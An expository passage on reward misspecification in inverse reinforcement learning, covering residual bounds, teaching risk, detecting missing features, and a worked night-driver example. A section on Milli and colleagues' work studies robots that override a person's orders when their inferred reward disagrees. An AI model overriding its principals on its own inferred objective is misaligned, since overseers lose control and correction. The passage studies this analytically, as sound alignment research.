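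The bound of 80 is somewhat loose. Adding 2 to the residual everywhere changes both policies' values equally and leaves a residual between −2 and +2, which halves the bound to 40. When the minutes match, the actual loss is four points for each extra household that the learner wakes.

How many the copy wakes depends on where the driver goes. If the driver meets only the household junction, matching the average of 9.76 minutes means taking the long route 88% of the time, so the copy wakes the household exactly as often as the driver does and loses nothing. This holds even though the weight that explains the behaviour, +1 per minute, has the wrong sign. Matching the average constrains the copy less when the driver meets the household pair and the quiet pair equally often, because many policies then average 9 minutes.

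| Policy | Minutes per trip | Households woken per trip | True reward per trip | Discounted loss against the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver | 9 | 0.06 | −9.24 | – |
| Coin flip at the start: always the long route or always the short one | 9 | 0.25 | −10 | 7.6 |
| Short route past the household, long route on quiet nights | 9 | 0.50 | −11 | 17.6 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns the coin-flip policy if it starts from always taking the short route. The last policy in the table is the worst one that still matches the driver's minutes, and it is also well within the bound.

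Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could inspect the collected policies and pick an acceptable one, as they did in the driving simulator. The designer might notice that a policy wakes people even though the learner has no feature for it. Their experiments did not test this. In a gridworld with 64 regions, they gave the learner either all 64 region features or only those with a nonzero reward, so it never lacked a feature that affected the reward.

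### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), found a drawback in this method, which is that a learner that matches a poor demonstrator will perform poorly too. They recast the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst relative to the demonstrator. They assume that the learner knows the sign of each weight, for instance that extra minutes are bad. Their guarantee is

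V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v\* − ε,

where v\* is the value of the game. It is never negative, and a positive v\* means that the learner can beat the demonstrator whatever the weights are.

They also define the representation error, ε_R, as the largest residual left by the best allowed weights. Their Theorem 2 requires the tolerance ε to exceed 2ε_R / (1 − γ), along with terms for sampling and computation. This agrees with the derivation above and gives the constant that Abbeel and Ng left out.

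The same residual term can accompany very different behaviour. Suppose that the minutes-only learner sees only the household junction and knows that minutes are bad. With a single feature, the opponent has no choice of weights, so the learner minimises minutes by taking the short route every night. It saves 17.6 discounted minutes compared with the driver, but does worse by 17.6 on the driver's reward, because each time it saves two minutes it also wakes the household. The theorem still holds, since its tolerance here is at least 80. But correct knowledge about minutes has made the result worse, because the learner has treated the driver's detour as a mistake to correct.

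Without that knowledge, Syed and Schapire can include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed. The opponent can then penalise a deviation in either direction, so the learner goes back to matching the driver.

### What more demonstrations can fix

More demonstrations reduce the feature mismatch but not the residual term. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a newer result with the same structure for entropy-regularised IRL, the family that includes the maximum causal entropy model, with rewards that are linear in known features. Up to constant factors, the divergence between the demonstrator's whole trajectories and the learner's is at most the divergence of the best policy that any reward in the class induces, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n for n demonstrations. The corresponding term in earlier IRL guarantees shrank only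 as 1/√n.

Their theorem explicitly allows for misspecification, but the faster rate is the rate at which the learner approaches the best reward in its class. For the minutes-only learner with both pairs of routes, that reward is w = 0. The divergence from the driver is then 0.33 per trip, and more trips will not reduce it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also discuss how well the learner performs under a reward it was not trained on. They can bound the loss directly if that reward is in the class, but otherwise the bound has to depend on how close whole trajectories are. Such a bound can cover an omitted feature, because two policies that produce nearly the same trajectories accumulate nearly the same amount of any feature recorded in those trajectories.

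When the records leave out a feature, a learner can reproduce the recorded trajectories perfectly and still do worse than the driver. Suppose the log shows only "10 minutes or 8 minutes" and the household is at home on half of all nights. The driver takes each route half the time overall, so a learner that does the same matches the log. But the learner wakes 0.25 households per night, while the driver wakes 0.06. The residual bound still covers this case because its derivation needs only a limit on e(s) in the real world, whether or not the learner observes what e(s) depends on.

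### Who knows how large the residual is?

The bound is useful only to someone who can put a number on e_max, and that number can't be worked out from behaviour. At the household junction, the minutes-only learner fits the driver perfectly although the residual is 4. Even where the fit is poor, the size of the misfit is a poor guide to the residual. If the driver minded waking the household a hundred times as much, the choice of routes would change only a little, but the bound would rise from 80 to 8,000.

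An average over the driver's own trips can't replace the maximum either. Suppose another street has ten bedrooms and the driver never uses it. Its residual of −40 contributes nothing to that average, but a policy that matches the driver's minutes could use the street every night, so the bound has to count it. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla later developed a geometric measure of how much of the true reward a learner's features miss.

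In practice, the bound on the residual comes from a person's judgement. A bound of 0.05 means that no trip disturbs people by more than three seconds' worth of driving. A designer can defend that number only after considering the sleeping household and deciding that it hardly matters. Abbeel and Ng observe that linearity is a fairly mild assumption when the set of features is rich enough, but whether a set is rich enough depends on the same judgement.

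The derivation does not require R\* to be the demonstrator's own reward. R\* could instead be a reward that gives sleeping people the weight they deserve, regardless of how much the driver cares about them. The bound then limits how much worse than the driver the learner can be by a moral standard. This may not be much reassurance, because a driver who is indifferent to noise takes the short route past the household on 88% of nights, and a learner that does exactly the same has a loss of zero.

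### Optimising an incomplete objective

Matching gives the learner no reason to push minutes below the driver's average. A system that optimises a learned reward does have such a reason. If ŵ is the learned weight vector, steps like those above show that the best policy for ŵ · φ falls short of the truly best policy by at most

2 · max |R\*(s) − ŵ · φ(s)| / (1 − γ).

This bound resembles the earlier one but measures the residual from the weights the learner found, which may be far from the best ones. The learner that saw only the household junction scores a 20-minute route past five households at +20 instead of −40. If such routes are available, this difference of 60 makes the bound 1,200.

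Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when the loss has no limit in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person's utility increases with each of L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective covers only J of them (J < L). The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. An agent that keeps optimising its objective will take resources from the omitted attributes until they reach their lowest possible level. The main theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the person's utility to fall without limit, whichever incomplete objective the agent has. Roughly, lowering the omitted attributes must be able to reduce utility by more than raising the included ones can restore.

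Suppose a city divides a budget of 1 between speed, x, and quiet, y, and its residents' utility is ln x + ln y. An even split gives them −1.39. An agent that cares only about speed might first move to 0.9 and 0.1, where utility is −2.41, and later to 0.999 and 0.001, where it is −6.91. As the agent keeps shifting the budget towards speed, utility falls without limit. The bounds above do not limit this loss because the residual, ln y, is unbounded.

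The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, it does not apply if the city contains only five bedrooms and each accounts for at most 4 points of harm a night, because the total harm is then limited to 20 points a night. The model also starts from an objective that is already incomplete and does not describe how the agent would come to have it, while an IRL learner might also get the sign of a listed feature wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the objective refers to the full state of the world or if they can revise it as the agent proceeds.

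### A lower bound from September 2026

The largest residual is a severe measure, and an average would give rare exceptions little weight. However, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that a small average error allows a much larger loss. Their learner has a table of past decisions, each recording a context, the action that someone took in it and a noisy numerical reward. It has to use this table to choose a good action for each context. It also has a finite class F of candidate reward functions, the best of which has an average squared error of ε on the data.

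Two other quantities enter the result. N is the number of observations, and C is a coverage coefficient that measures how rarely the data include actions that might be best. If the rarest such action makes up a third of the choices in every context, C is 3. For any C of at least 2, any small enough ε and enough observations, Lee and colleagues construct a problem in which every learner faces some true reward that makes its expected loss at least

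(1/48) · (√(Cε) + R_max √(C log₂|F| / N)),

where R_max is the largest possible reward. More data shrink the part that contains N, but √(Cε) remains. Because of the square root, reducing the average squared error a hundredfold reduces this remainder only tenfold.

The result applies to every learner, including those that choose policies not derived from any function in F. So no algorithm can guarantee, from a small average error alone, that its loss will vanish with more data. The result is consistent with guarantees based on the largest error. In the construction, the largest error is √(2Cε), so the unavoidable loss is proportional to it, much as in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

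This is an artificial worst case. The construction spreads the omitted differences over a number of contexts that grows with N, so none of them appears often enough in the learner's data. Lee and colleagues therefore describe it as a statement about finite samples. It does not prove that learning is impossible in one fixed problem as data accumulate.

The setting also differs from IRL, so the lower bound does not carry over without a new proof. The learner sees rewards instead of a demonstrator's choices, no decision affects later ones, and the comparison is with the best possible policy. With R_max = 1, C = 2 and ε = 0.001, the learner sees each difficult context about 12 times on average. The two actions differ by only 0.06 in expected reward, and each observed reward is either 0 or 1, so 12 observations give very little evidence of which action is better. A demonstrator who always chose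 the better action would reveal it on the first visit.

Lee and colleagues also identify a kind of omitted feature whose effect a learner can avoid. In one of their examples, one action is better than another by an eighth of the maximum reward in both of two contexts. One context adds three quarters of the maximum to the reward for both actions, and the data mostly pair the worse action with that context. A learner that fits the rewards directly, with no term for the context, will probably conclude that the worse action is better. A learner that fits differences between actions in the same context will almost certainly identify the better action once it has seen enough contexts. So an omitted feature need not matter if it adds the same amount to every available route. The sleeping household is on only one of the routes, so omitting it does matter.

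### Missing and wrongly fixed features in a building

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, from November 2026, tests bad feature sets directly. A designer chooses the insulation and airflow for a simulated eight-zone building, and a heating and cooling controller responds according to a reward the designer cannot see. The designer infers this reward by IRL and uses it to predict how the controller will respond to changes. The score is the designer's return, and values closer to zero are better.

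| What the designer's model of the controller's reward contains | Designer's return |
|---|---|
| The right features | −129.6 |
| No product terms, although the true reward has them | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three weights fixed at wrong values | −129.9 |
| The three largest weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 |
| Two needless extra features | −131.8 |
| No prediction of the controller's response | −153.2 |

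On this evidence, omitting features or fixing their weights at wrong values did almost no harm, but the designer's return is a poor guide to whether the inferred reward is right. Fixing the three largest weights at their true values did more harm than fixing two of them and a smaller weight at wrong values. When the true reward contained product terms, a designer who knew it exactly scored between −155.8 and −171.4, far worse than one who inferred it with those terms missing. The paper attributes this to the method discarding directions in which the data contain little information, which smooths the optimisation and keeps the designer out of poor local optima.

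The same tendency explains why the wrong weights barely changed the score. They belonged to the three features that varied least in the controller's behaviour, and the method made little use of those features. The true weights were 8, 3 and 8, but the test fixed all three at 1. Anyone reading the controller's reward from these weights would have been wrong by a factor of up to eight, and could hardly have detected the error from the score.

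## Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla's bound for a learner that lacks some features

Abbeel and Ng's bound requires a limit on how much a reward computed from the features can differ from the true reward in any state. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, replace that limit with a number that depends on which features are missing and how much weight they have in the true reward.

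In Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla's model, a teacher demonstrates a task and a learner copies it. The true reward is a weighted sum of k features, w\* · φ(s), with w\* scaled to length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) rather than φ(s), where A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. The simplest kind of A keeps some features and drops the rest. For the minutes-only learner, φ(s) lists minutes and households woken, and A = (1 0) keeps only the minutes. The learner then runs a feature-matching algorithm such as Abbeel and Ng's, so its policy reproduces the teacher's totals for each entry of Aφ(s).

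### Five cells in a row

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells whose rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (before scaling). An agent starts in a random cell and has to move one cell left or right at every step. Under the best policy, the agent moves right until it reaches the last two cells and then alternates between them, which earns an average of 0.75 per step in the long run. The learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell.

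A policy that heads left and alternates between the first two cells passes through the middle as often as the demonstrations do, so it matches them perfectly on the features this learner has. But its reward is −0.75 per step, the lowest possible for any policy. The learner can therefore end up with the worst possible policy even when the demonstrations are perfect, however many it receives.

The teacher can raise the learner's worst-case reward by demonstrating a policy that earns less. Suppose the teacher goes to the middle and then alternates between it and the cell to its right, earning 0.25 per step. No policy visits the middle more often, so any policy that matches this one must stay within one cell of the middle, and the worst such policy earns −0.25 per step.

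The night driver could use the same trick. If the household pair and the quiet pair come up equally often, the best policy takes the long route at the household junction and the short one at the quiet junction. It averages 9 minutes and a reward of −9 per trip, but a learner that matches the 9 minutes might do the reverse and average −11. If the driver always took the long route instead, the driver's average reward would fall to −10, but the learner could match the 10-minute average only by always taking the long route too. It would then also average −10 and never wake anybody.

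*Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for learners that have all the reward features but also have preferences of their own. In its gridworlds, the most valuable objects were sometimes near cells that a learner wanted to avoid. A learner with two such preferences earned an average reward of 0.01 when the teacher ignored them and demonstrated the best policy, and 7.20 when the teacher took them into account. A learner with no such preferences earned about 8.

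### Teaching risk

The two mirror-image policies in the row of cells differ in a way that the learner cannot see. Teaching risk measures how much a difference of that kind can matter:

ρ(A; w\*) = the largest value of w\* · v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

Here v is a difference in feature totals, and Av = 0 means that the learner can't see it. These invisible differences form a subspace called the kernel of A. ρ is the length of the projection of w\* onto the kernel, or equivalently the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if the true reward doesn't depend on anything invisible to the learner, and 1 if it depends only on what is invisible. In the row of cells, the middle cell has a weight of 0, so ρ is 1.

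The driver's weights of −1 and −4 form a vector of length √17, and the minutes-only learner's kernel is the household axis, so its teaching risk is 4/√17, or about 0.97. If the driver's weight on waking a household were −0.1 instead, the risk would be about 0.10. The direction of the features matters more than their number, since a learner whose single feature was "minutes plus four times households" would have a risk of 0.

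Theorem 1 turns this number into a guarantee. Suppose the learner's policy matches the teacher's feature totals to within ε, as the learner sees them. Then

|w\* · μ_T − w\* · μ_L| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · D,

where μ_T and μ_L are the feature expectations of the teacher and the learner. D is the diameter of the set of achievable feature expectations, meaning the largest distance between those of any two policies. The factor σ(A) is the most that A can shrink a vector perpendicular to the kernel.

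The proof splits the vector μ_T − μ_L into a visible part, perpendicular to the kernel, and an invisible part inside it. The visible part has length at most ε/σ(A), because otherwise the learner would see a mismatch larger than ε. Since w\* has length 1, this part changes the reward by no more than its own length. The invisible part has length at most D, and by the definition of teaching risk it changes the reward by at most ρ per unit of length.

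The theorem assumes nothing about why the teacher behaves as they do, so, like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, it needs no behaviour model or prior. It is most informative when the omitted feature hardly matters. The following figures assume that the discount factor from one trip to the next is 0.9, both pairs of routes are equally common, and the learner matches the driver's minutes exactly. If the penalty for waking a household is 0.1, the theorem limits the learner's loss to 2.1, while the best and worst policies differ by 19.5. If the penalty is 4, the limit is 82, but no two policies differ by more than 20, so the theorem rules out no possible loss.

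### The number depends on the units

Measuring the driving time in hours instead of minutes changes the weight on time from −1 to −60 and lowers the teaching risk from 0.97 to 0.07, even though the driver and the learner stay the same.

| Unit of driving time | Weight per unit | Teaching risk | Diameter D | Limit on the loss, in the driver's own points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −1/60 | 1.00 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
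| Minute | −1 | 0.97 | 20.6 | 82 |
| Hour | −60 | 0.07 | 5.01 | 20.04 |

The diameter D changes too, because it combines time and households in a single distance. Multiplying the bound by the length of the unscaled weights converts it back to the driver's own points. That length times the teaching risk is always 4, the weight on a household, so the last column depends on the units only through D. The fall in risk from 0.97 to 0.07 therefore greatly overstates the improvement in the guarantee, and even the limit for hours is just above the 20 points that separate the best policy from the worst.

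One can avoid the problem here by multiplying the household weight by the largest possible difference in the discounted number of households woken, which gives 4 × 5 = 20 in any units. One can infer little about safety from a teaching risk of 0.07 without knowing the units.

Benac and colleagues had the same difficulty measuring how much information a dataset leaves out. If the reward is linear, giving the missing quantity a larger weight can make it look arbitrarily small. They therefore fixed how missing information enters the reward, so that its size is tied to the size of the change in reward.

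### When the best policy looks suboptimal

A learner that lacks features may also fail to recognise good behaviour. Proposition 1 shows that if the teaching risk is above 0, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent, except a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. The driver's best policy averages 9 minutes. If the learner's reward depends only on minutes, a negative weight makes 8 better than 9 and a positive weight makes 10 better, so no nonzero weight makes 9 optimal.

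The proposition assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. Each point on a smooth boundary is optimal for only one direction of the weights, so leaving out part of the true weights always moves the optimum. At a corner, one policy can be optimal for a range of weights. Haug and colleagues describe smoothness as a technical assumption, but their environments have finitely many states and actions, so the set has flat sides and corners whenever it has two or more dimensions.

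If the driver gives a household a weight of only 0.1, the teaching risk is 0.10, but taking the short route every time is both truly optimal and optimal for a learner that knows only that minutes are bad. The proposition is therefore false without its assumption, and a small omission may not show in optimal behaviour.

Theorem 2 limits how bad the optimal policy can look. For at least one reward that the learner can represent, with weights of length 1, the policy falls short of the learner's apparent optimum by at most

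D · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. The proof doesn't use smoothness. For the minutes-only learner the limit is 82 minutes when a household costs 4, and the true shortfall is 10. As ρ approaches 1 the limit grows without bound, so the theorem offers nothing in the five-cell example.

### Choosing which feature to add

Since demonstrations alone can't give a useful guarantee when the risk is high, Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add features, which means adding rows to A. This could mean installing a sensor on a car, or pointing out something a human learner had overlooked. A teacher who could add any feature would add the true reward, w\* · φ(s), and the risk would drop to 0, so Haug and colleagues restrict the teacher to a fixed list. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, adds the feature on the list that lowers the teaching risk most, lets the learner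 train again, and repeats.

Before testing the algorithm, Haug and colleagues checked whether teaching risk predicts performance. They divided 20-by-20 gridworlds into 100 blocks, with one feature per block and random weights. For each number of rows from 1 to 100, they drew five random matrices A, and the learner matched an optimal policy's totals as seen through A. Performance varied less as the risk fell. But learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so Haug and colleagues conclude that Theorem 1 is generally far too cautious. High risk did less harm when the agent discounted the future less, probably because the learner could then do well by reaching a distant good state instead of the nearest one.

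These random matrices are a poor model of a designer who forgets households. Such a designer removes all the information about one feature, but each row of a random matrix mixes many features, so the learner loses a little information about every feature. The risk also falls slowly as rows are added. If the rows point in uniformly random directions, the typical risk is 0.71 for a learner with 50 of the 100 rows and 0.32 for one with 90.

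The comparison of teaching methods averaged results over 100 runs, each with a new gridworld and a list of 70 random features. TRGREEDY consistently did better than adding features at random. A teacher who picked the feature that would give the best performance in the next round did slightly better than TRGREEDY, but had to simulate the learner's training for every candidate. That took much longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm, whereas TRGREEDY needs only A and the true weights. In smaller grids with a few very good and very bad blocks, TRGREEDY usually began with the features for those blocks.

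Even when the risk is 0, the learner may in practice miss a new feature that it senses only weakly. Suppose the car gets a sensor that registers a woken household at a hundredth of full strength. Nothing is invisible now, so ρ is 0, but σ(A) is 0.01 and the other term in Theorem 1 becomes 100ε. The learner would have to match the driver's totals a hundred times more precisely to get the same guarantee as with a full-strength sensor.

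### What the teacher has to know

The teacher in this scheme knows both the true weights and what the learner can't see. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, where the paper was published, asked how anyone could compute the teaching risk in practice, since people usually turn to IRL because they don't know the weights. The reviewer was partly satisfied by the reply and raised the paper's score. But the difficulty remains for a designer who works alone. If the weights could be anything, they could lie entirely in the kernel, so the worst-case risk is 1 for every learner with even one missing direction.

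Another reviewer objected that the theory and experiments cover only linear rewards and linear worldviews. Haug and colleagues leave nonlinear settings to future work. The bound also applies to one environment at a time, because both the matching and the diameter D depend on the available routes. If a learner matches the driver's minutes in one city, the bound does not guarantee how well it will do in another.

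If the driver doesn't care about waking people, the household weight in w\* is 0, and the minutes-only learner's teaching risk is also 0. As with Abbeel and Ng's bound, a moral standard could replace the driver's own reward, but somebody would have to supply its weights.

### Can teachers find out what the learner lacks?

The teacher must also know the learner's worldview, which may be easier to discover. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues that compared a bad prior with a missing feature, an idealised teacher used the robot's guesses to work out which feature the robot lacked. But this teacher's list of possible learners always included the real one, so the researchers also tried the idea with people.

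They asked 87 people online to teach a virtual robot to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught one kind of robot twice. The first time, the robot gave no feedback. The second time, it moved to its predicted bin before receiving the answer.

| The robot being taught | Effect of feedback on what the robot learned | Effect on the teacher's picture of the robot |
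|---|---|---|
| Has both features and an even prior | No significant difference | More accurate for both rules |
| Has a prior that strongly favours the nearest bin | Better | No significant change reported |
| Has no shape feature | Worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

When the robot had a bad prior or lacked a feature, feedback led people to show it more objects from the outer ring, where it was making mistakes. These extra examples corrected the bad prior, but the robot without a shape feature could not use them, and people kept trying for longer before they realised that the task was impossible. That robot probably performed worse because it fitted the examples with the features it had, which would have disturbed the nearest-bin rule it could learn.

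Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice might explain some of the gain with the bad prior, but it can't easily explain why the other robot got worse. Huang and colleagues also had 17 people teach a physical robot that signalled its guess by looking at a bin. This experiment tested only the bad prior, and performance improved only for the nine people who understood what the gaze meant.

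People could learn from the feedback that something was missing, but they had no way to add it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) provides a way. To teach a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person moves the arm outwards from above the laptop several times, in different directions. A small neural network learns a feature whose value falls along each of these movements. The robot then adds the feature to its reward with a weight of 0 and uses the person's original correction to adjust the weight. The person doesn't need to know the weights, and the feature needn't be linear, which removes two of the limits on Haug and colleagues' method. The resulting rewards generalised better than those a standard deep IRL method learned from demonstrations, and they required much less human input. However, the paper has no counterpart to Theorem 1, so it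 gives no bound on the error if the person teaches the feature badly.

The movements can also be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a harmless cup beside the laptop, so that moving the arm away from one also moved it away from the other. None of the four models they tested could learn from such movements that only the laptop mattered. When they instead moved the laptop and had the robot repeat the same motion, one of the four models learned nearly the right feature. They generated the teaching examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with other people.

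They also tried to teach the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The 2020 method learned the same feature for open and closed cups, because its input doesn't include whether a cup is open.

A robot can ask for help with a feature it already has. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people demonstrate a task to a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a normalised scale. When it asked for demonstrations without naming a feature, the reward got slightly worse. But the method chooses from a list of candidate features, so a learner with only minutes on its list would never ask about households.

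People also need a reason to start teaching, and the minutes-only learner's perfect fit at the household junction gives them none. Bobu and Peng (2022) call this kind of misleading fit "feature confusion" in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*.

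## Detecting a missing feature from behaviour the learner cannot explain

If every reward in the class predicts the driver's choices poorly, the class may lack a feature the driver cares about, and people have a reason to look for one. A learner can check for a poor fit without knowing what the missing feature is.

Adding the quiet pair produces such a misfit. The learner's best weight is then 0, which predicts an even split at each junction. After 20 trips through each, a typical record would show 18 long routes at the household junction and 2 at the quiet one. If the even split were correct, 18 or more long routes in 20 trips through a given junction would occur only about once in 5,000 such records.

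But the learner has to compare its predictions with the choices at each junction separately. With a weight of 0 it gives every choice a probability of one half, so the data have the same total likelihood as data from a driver who flips a coin.

| What the learner has seen | Best weight per minute | Predicted share of long routes | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household pair only | +1 | 88% | 88% |
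| Both pairs equally often | 0 | 50% at each junction | 88% and 12% |
| Household pair on 5% of trips, quiet pair on the rest | −0.84 | 16% at each junction | 88% and 12% |
| Both pairs equally often, in a log that doesn't distinguish them | 0 | 50% | 50% |

### Estimating how reliable the person looks

In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues turn this check into an estimate. Most Boltzmann learners assume a fixed β. Theirs treats β as unknown and keeps a joint belief about it and the weights θ:

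P(θ, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ, β) · P(θ, β).

The length of the weight vector θ is fixed at 1, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving β would give the same predictions. If some θ explains the behaviour well, the belief concentrates on that θ with a high β. If none does, the person looks almost random under every θ, and the belief spreads out over low values of β. A robot could then stop and ask for help, or ignore that behaviour.

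In this scheme the minutes-only learner can choose a weight of +1 or −1. It estimates +1 with β = 1 after the household pair alone, but its best estimate of β is 0 under either weight after equal numbers of trips through both junctions.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward class had three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they asked people to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief was nearly uniform over θ, with more probability on the lowest values of β.

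A third task produced a misfit even though the robot had the right feature. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature summed the distance to the table over the whole movement, so the best trajectory drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which made a single demonstration look noisy. But from all 12 demonstrations together, the robot learned the correct weights with a reasonably high β.

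### Learning less from an unexplained push

A robot can also learn when somebody pushes it in the middle of a task. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body and happens to bring it closer to the table. A robot that has a feature for the table but none for people will infer that she wants the arm lower.

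Their robot judges each push by how efficiently it produced the change in the known features. Let u be the push and u\* the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. The estimate of β is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints). Suppose a push of length 3 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much as the actual push did. If the actual push had length 3.1, β̂ is 5.7. If it was mostly sideways and had length 5, β̂ is 0.22, which suggests that the person wanted something other than a lower arm.

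The robot then updates its weights, which in this paper are costs:

θ_new = θ − α · p · ΔΦ.

ΔΦ is the change in feature totals that the push caused, and α is the step size. The usual rule has p = 1. Here p is the probability that the push was about a feature the robot has. It compares two explanations:

p = P₁ e^(−θ_new · ΔΦ) / (P₁ e^(−θ_new · ΔΦ) + P₀ G(ΔΦ)).

P₁ is the probability, given β̂, that a known feature explains the push, P₀ is the probability that it does not, and G is a bell curve centred on no change. Because θ_new appears on both sides of the equation, the robot solves for it numerically. When p is close to 0, the weights hardly change.

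To learn which values of β̂ go with which kind of push, the researchers had 12 people each correct particular features of the arm's movement, then reran the analysis with different features removed from the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher for pushes about a feature the robot had (p = 0.0017) and near 0 for pushes about a feature it lacked. Pushes about a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot with the usual rule would have learned from them.

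A user study with 12 participants then compared the two rules. The robot carried a cup too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and it either had or lacked the feature that people were trying to correct. The researchers measured the difference between the feature totals of the robot's trajectory and those of the trajectory it should have learned. The cautious rule did significantly better when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the rules did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule. They didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which might be expected because the cautious rule ignores corrections it can't interpret.

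Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot learns less when it can't explain a correction but doesn't find out which feature is missing, and they doubt that one correction could ever contain enough information for that. Whether learning less is safe depends on the robot's prior beliefs. Suppose a car starts with a reward weight of −1 per minute of travel, and a passenger keeps steering it onto the long route to spare the household. If the car treats these corrections as unexplained, it avoids falsely concluding that the passenger likes long journeys, but it also keeps its old reward and drives past the bedroom window again the next night.

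### Orders that no weights would justify

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that decides whether to follow a person's orders. The person knows the true reward and orders an action in each round, but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses IRL to estimate the reward from all the orders so far, then takes the action that looks best. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience (the probability that it follows an order) and its "autonomy advantage" (how much more reward it earns than it would by always obeying).

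If its model is right, a robot that maximises reward under the average of its posterior, even when that means ignoring an order, never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. It does better unless the person is perfectly rational. A wrong β does no harm to a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood weights.

Missing features did more harm than superfluous ones in the simulations, where each round had 10 possible actions and the reward depended on 10 features with random weights. Reliability was 0.5 on the scale used here for β, which is the inverse of the paper's own β of 2. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more often than a robot with the correct model, and still reached the greatest possible advantage in the long run. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and their advantage could be negative, in which case the person would have been better off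 with a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that a designer should prefer too many features to too few.

If 5% of trips pass the household junction, the minutes-only car learns a weight of −0.84 and overrides every order to take the long route. On quiet nights this corrects the driver's occasional slips and gains an average of 0.24 points per trip, but at the household junction it loses 1.76 points per trip. The average over all trips is a gain of 0.14, so the car is a net benefit by the driver's own reward, even though it wakes the household every time. If 20% of trips pass the household, the average becomes a loss of 0.16.

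Milli and colleagues detect missing features by checking how the maximum-likelihood robot would respond to each order on its own. A robot that has seen only one order will follow it as long as some set of weights makes the ordered action best. (They cap the size of the weights at a very large number, because otherwise no single set fits best.) The robot first obeys every order for a trial period. For each of these orders, it works out which weights it would have inferred from that order alone and whether it would then have obeyed. If it would have disobeyed too often, it assumes that features are missing and continues to obey. With a trial period of 10 orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

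The night driver's 13-minute detour shows why one order can reveal a missing feature. If the routes take 8, 10 and 13 minutes, no weight on minutes makes the 10-minute route the single best one. At the household junction, the driver orders the 10-minute route 84% of the time, so the minutes-only robot would have followed only 16% of the orders. On quiet roads with the same three journey times, it would have followed 88%. The other 12% are the driver's slips, which the threshold has to allow for.

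Without the detour, the test fails to detect the missing feature even when the robot sees both pairs of routes. Every order passes on its own, because a positive weight justifies any order to take the 10-minute route and a negative weight justifies any order to take the 8-minute one. No single weight justifies all the orders, but a test that checks one order at a time can't detect that.

Having many features also weakens the test. When nine or more random features describe 10 actions, each action is best under some set of weights. In Milli and colleagues' setting, a robot with nine of the 10 relevant features would therefore almost always pass. Bobu and colleagues recognise the same weakness in their method and recommend collecting more varied data.

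### How much would have to be missing?

Sometimes the log omits the information that distinguishes one junction from another, so nobody can compare them. For such cases, Benac and colleagues assume that the people in the data are experts and look for the smallest amount of extra information that would make their actions look nearly optimal.

Each record n, such as one patient's stay in hospital, gets its own vector zₙ, which stands for everything that the expert knew and the data leave out. The problem is to

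minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ subject to (total mismatch between actions and the optimal policy) ≤ ζ,

where ζ is the mismatch that the analyst will accept. If every zₙ is 0, this is ordinary IRL. The vector enters the reward as a set of local adjustments:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) · zₙ,ₖ,ₐ.

Here r̄ is a reward that all records share, and κ(x, μₖ) is close to 1 when the recorded state x is near a chosen point μₖ and falls towards 0 as x moves away from it. So zₙ can make a treatment more attractive for one patient in one kind of situation.

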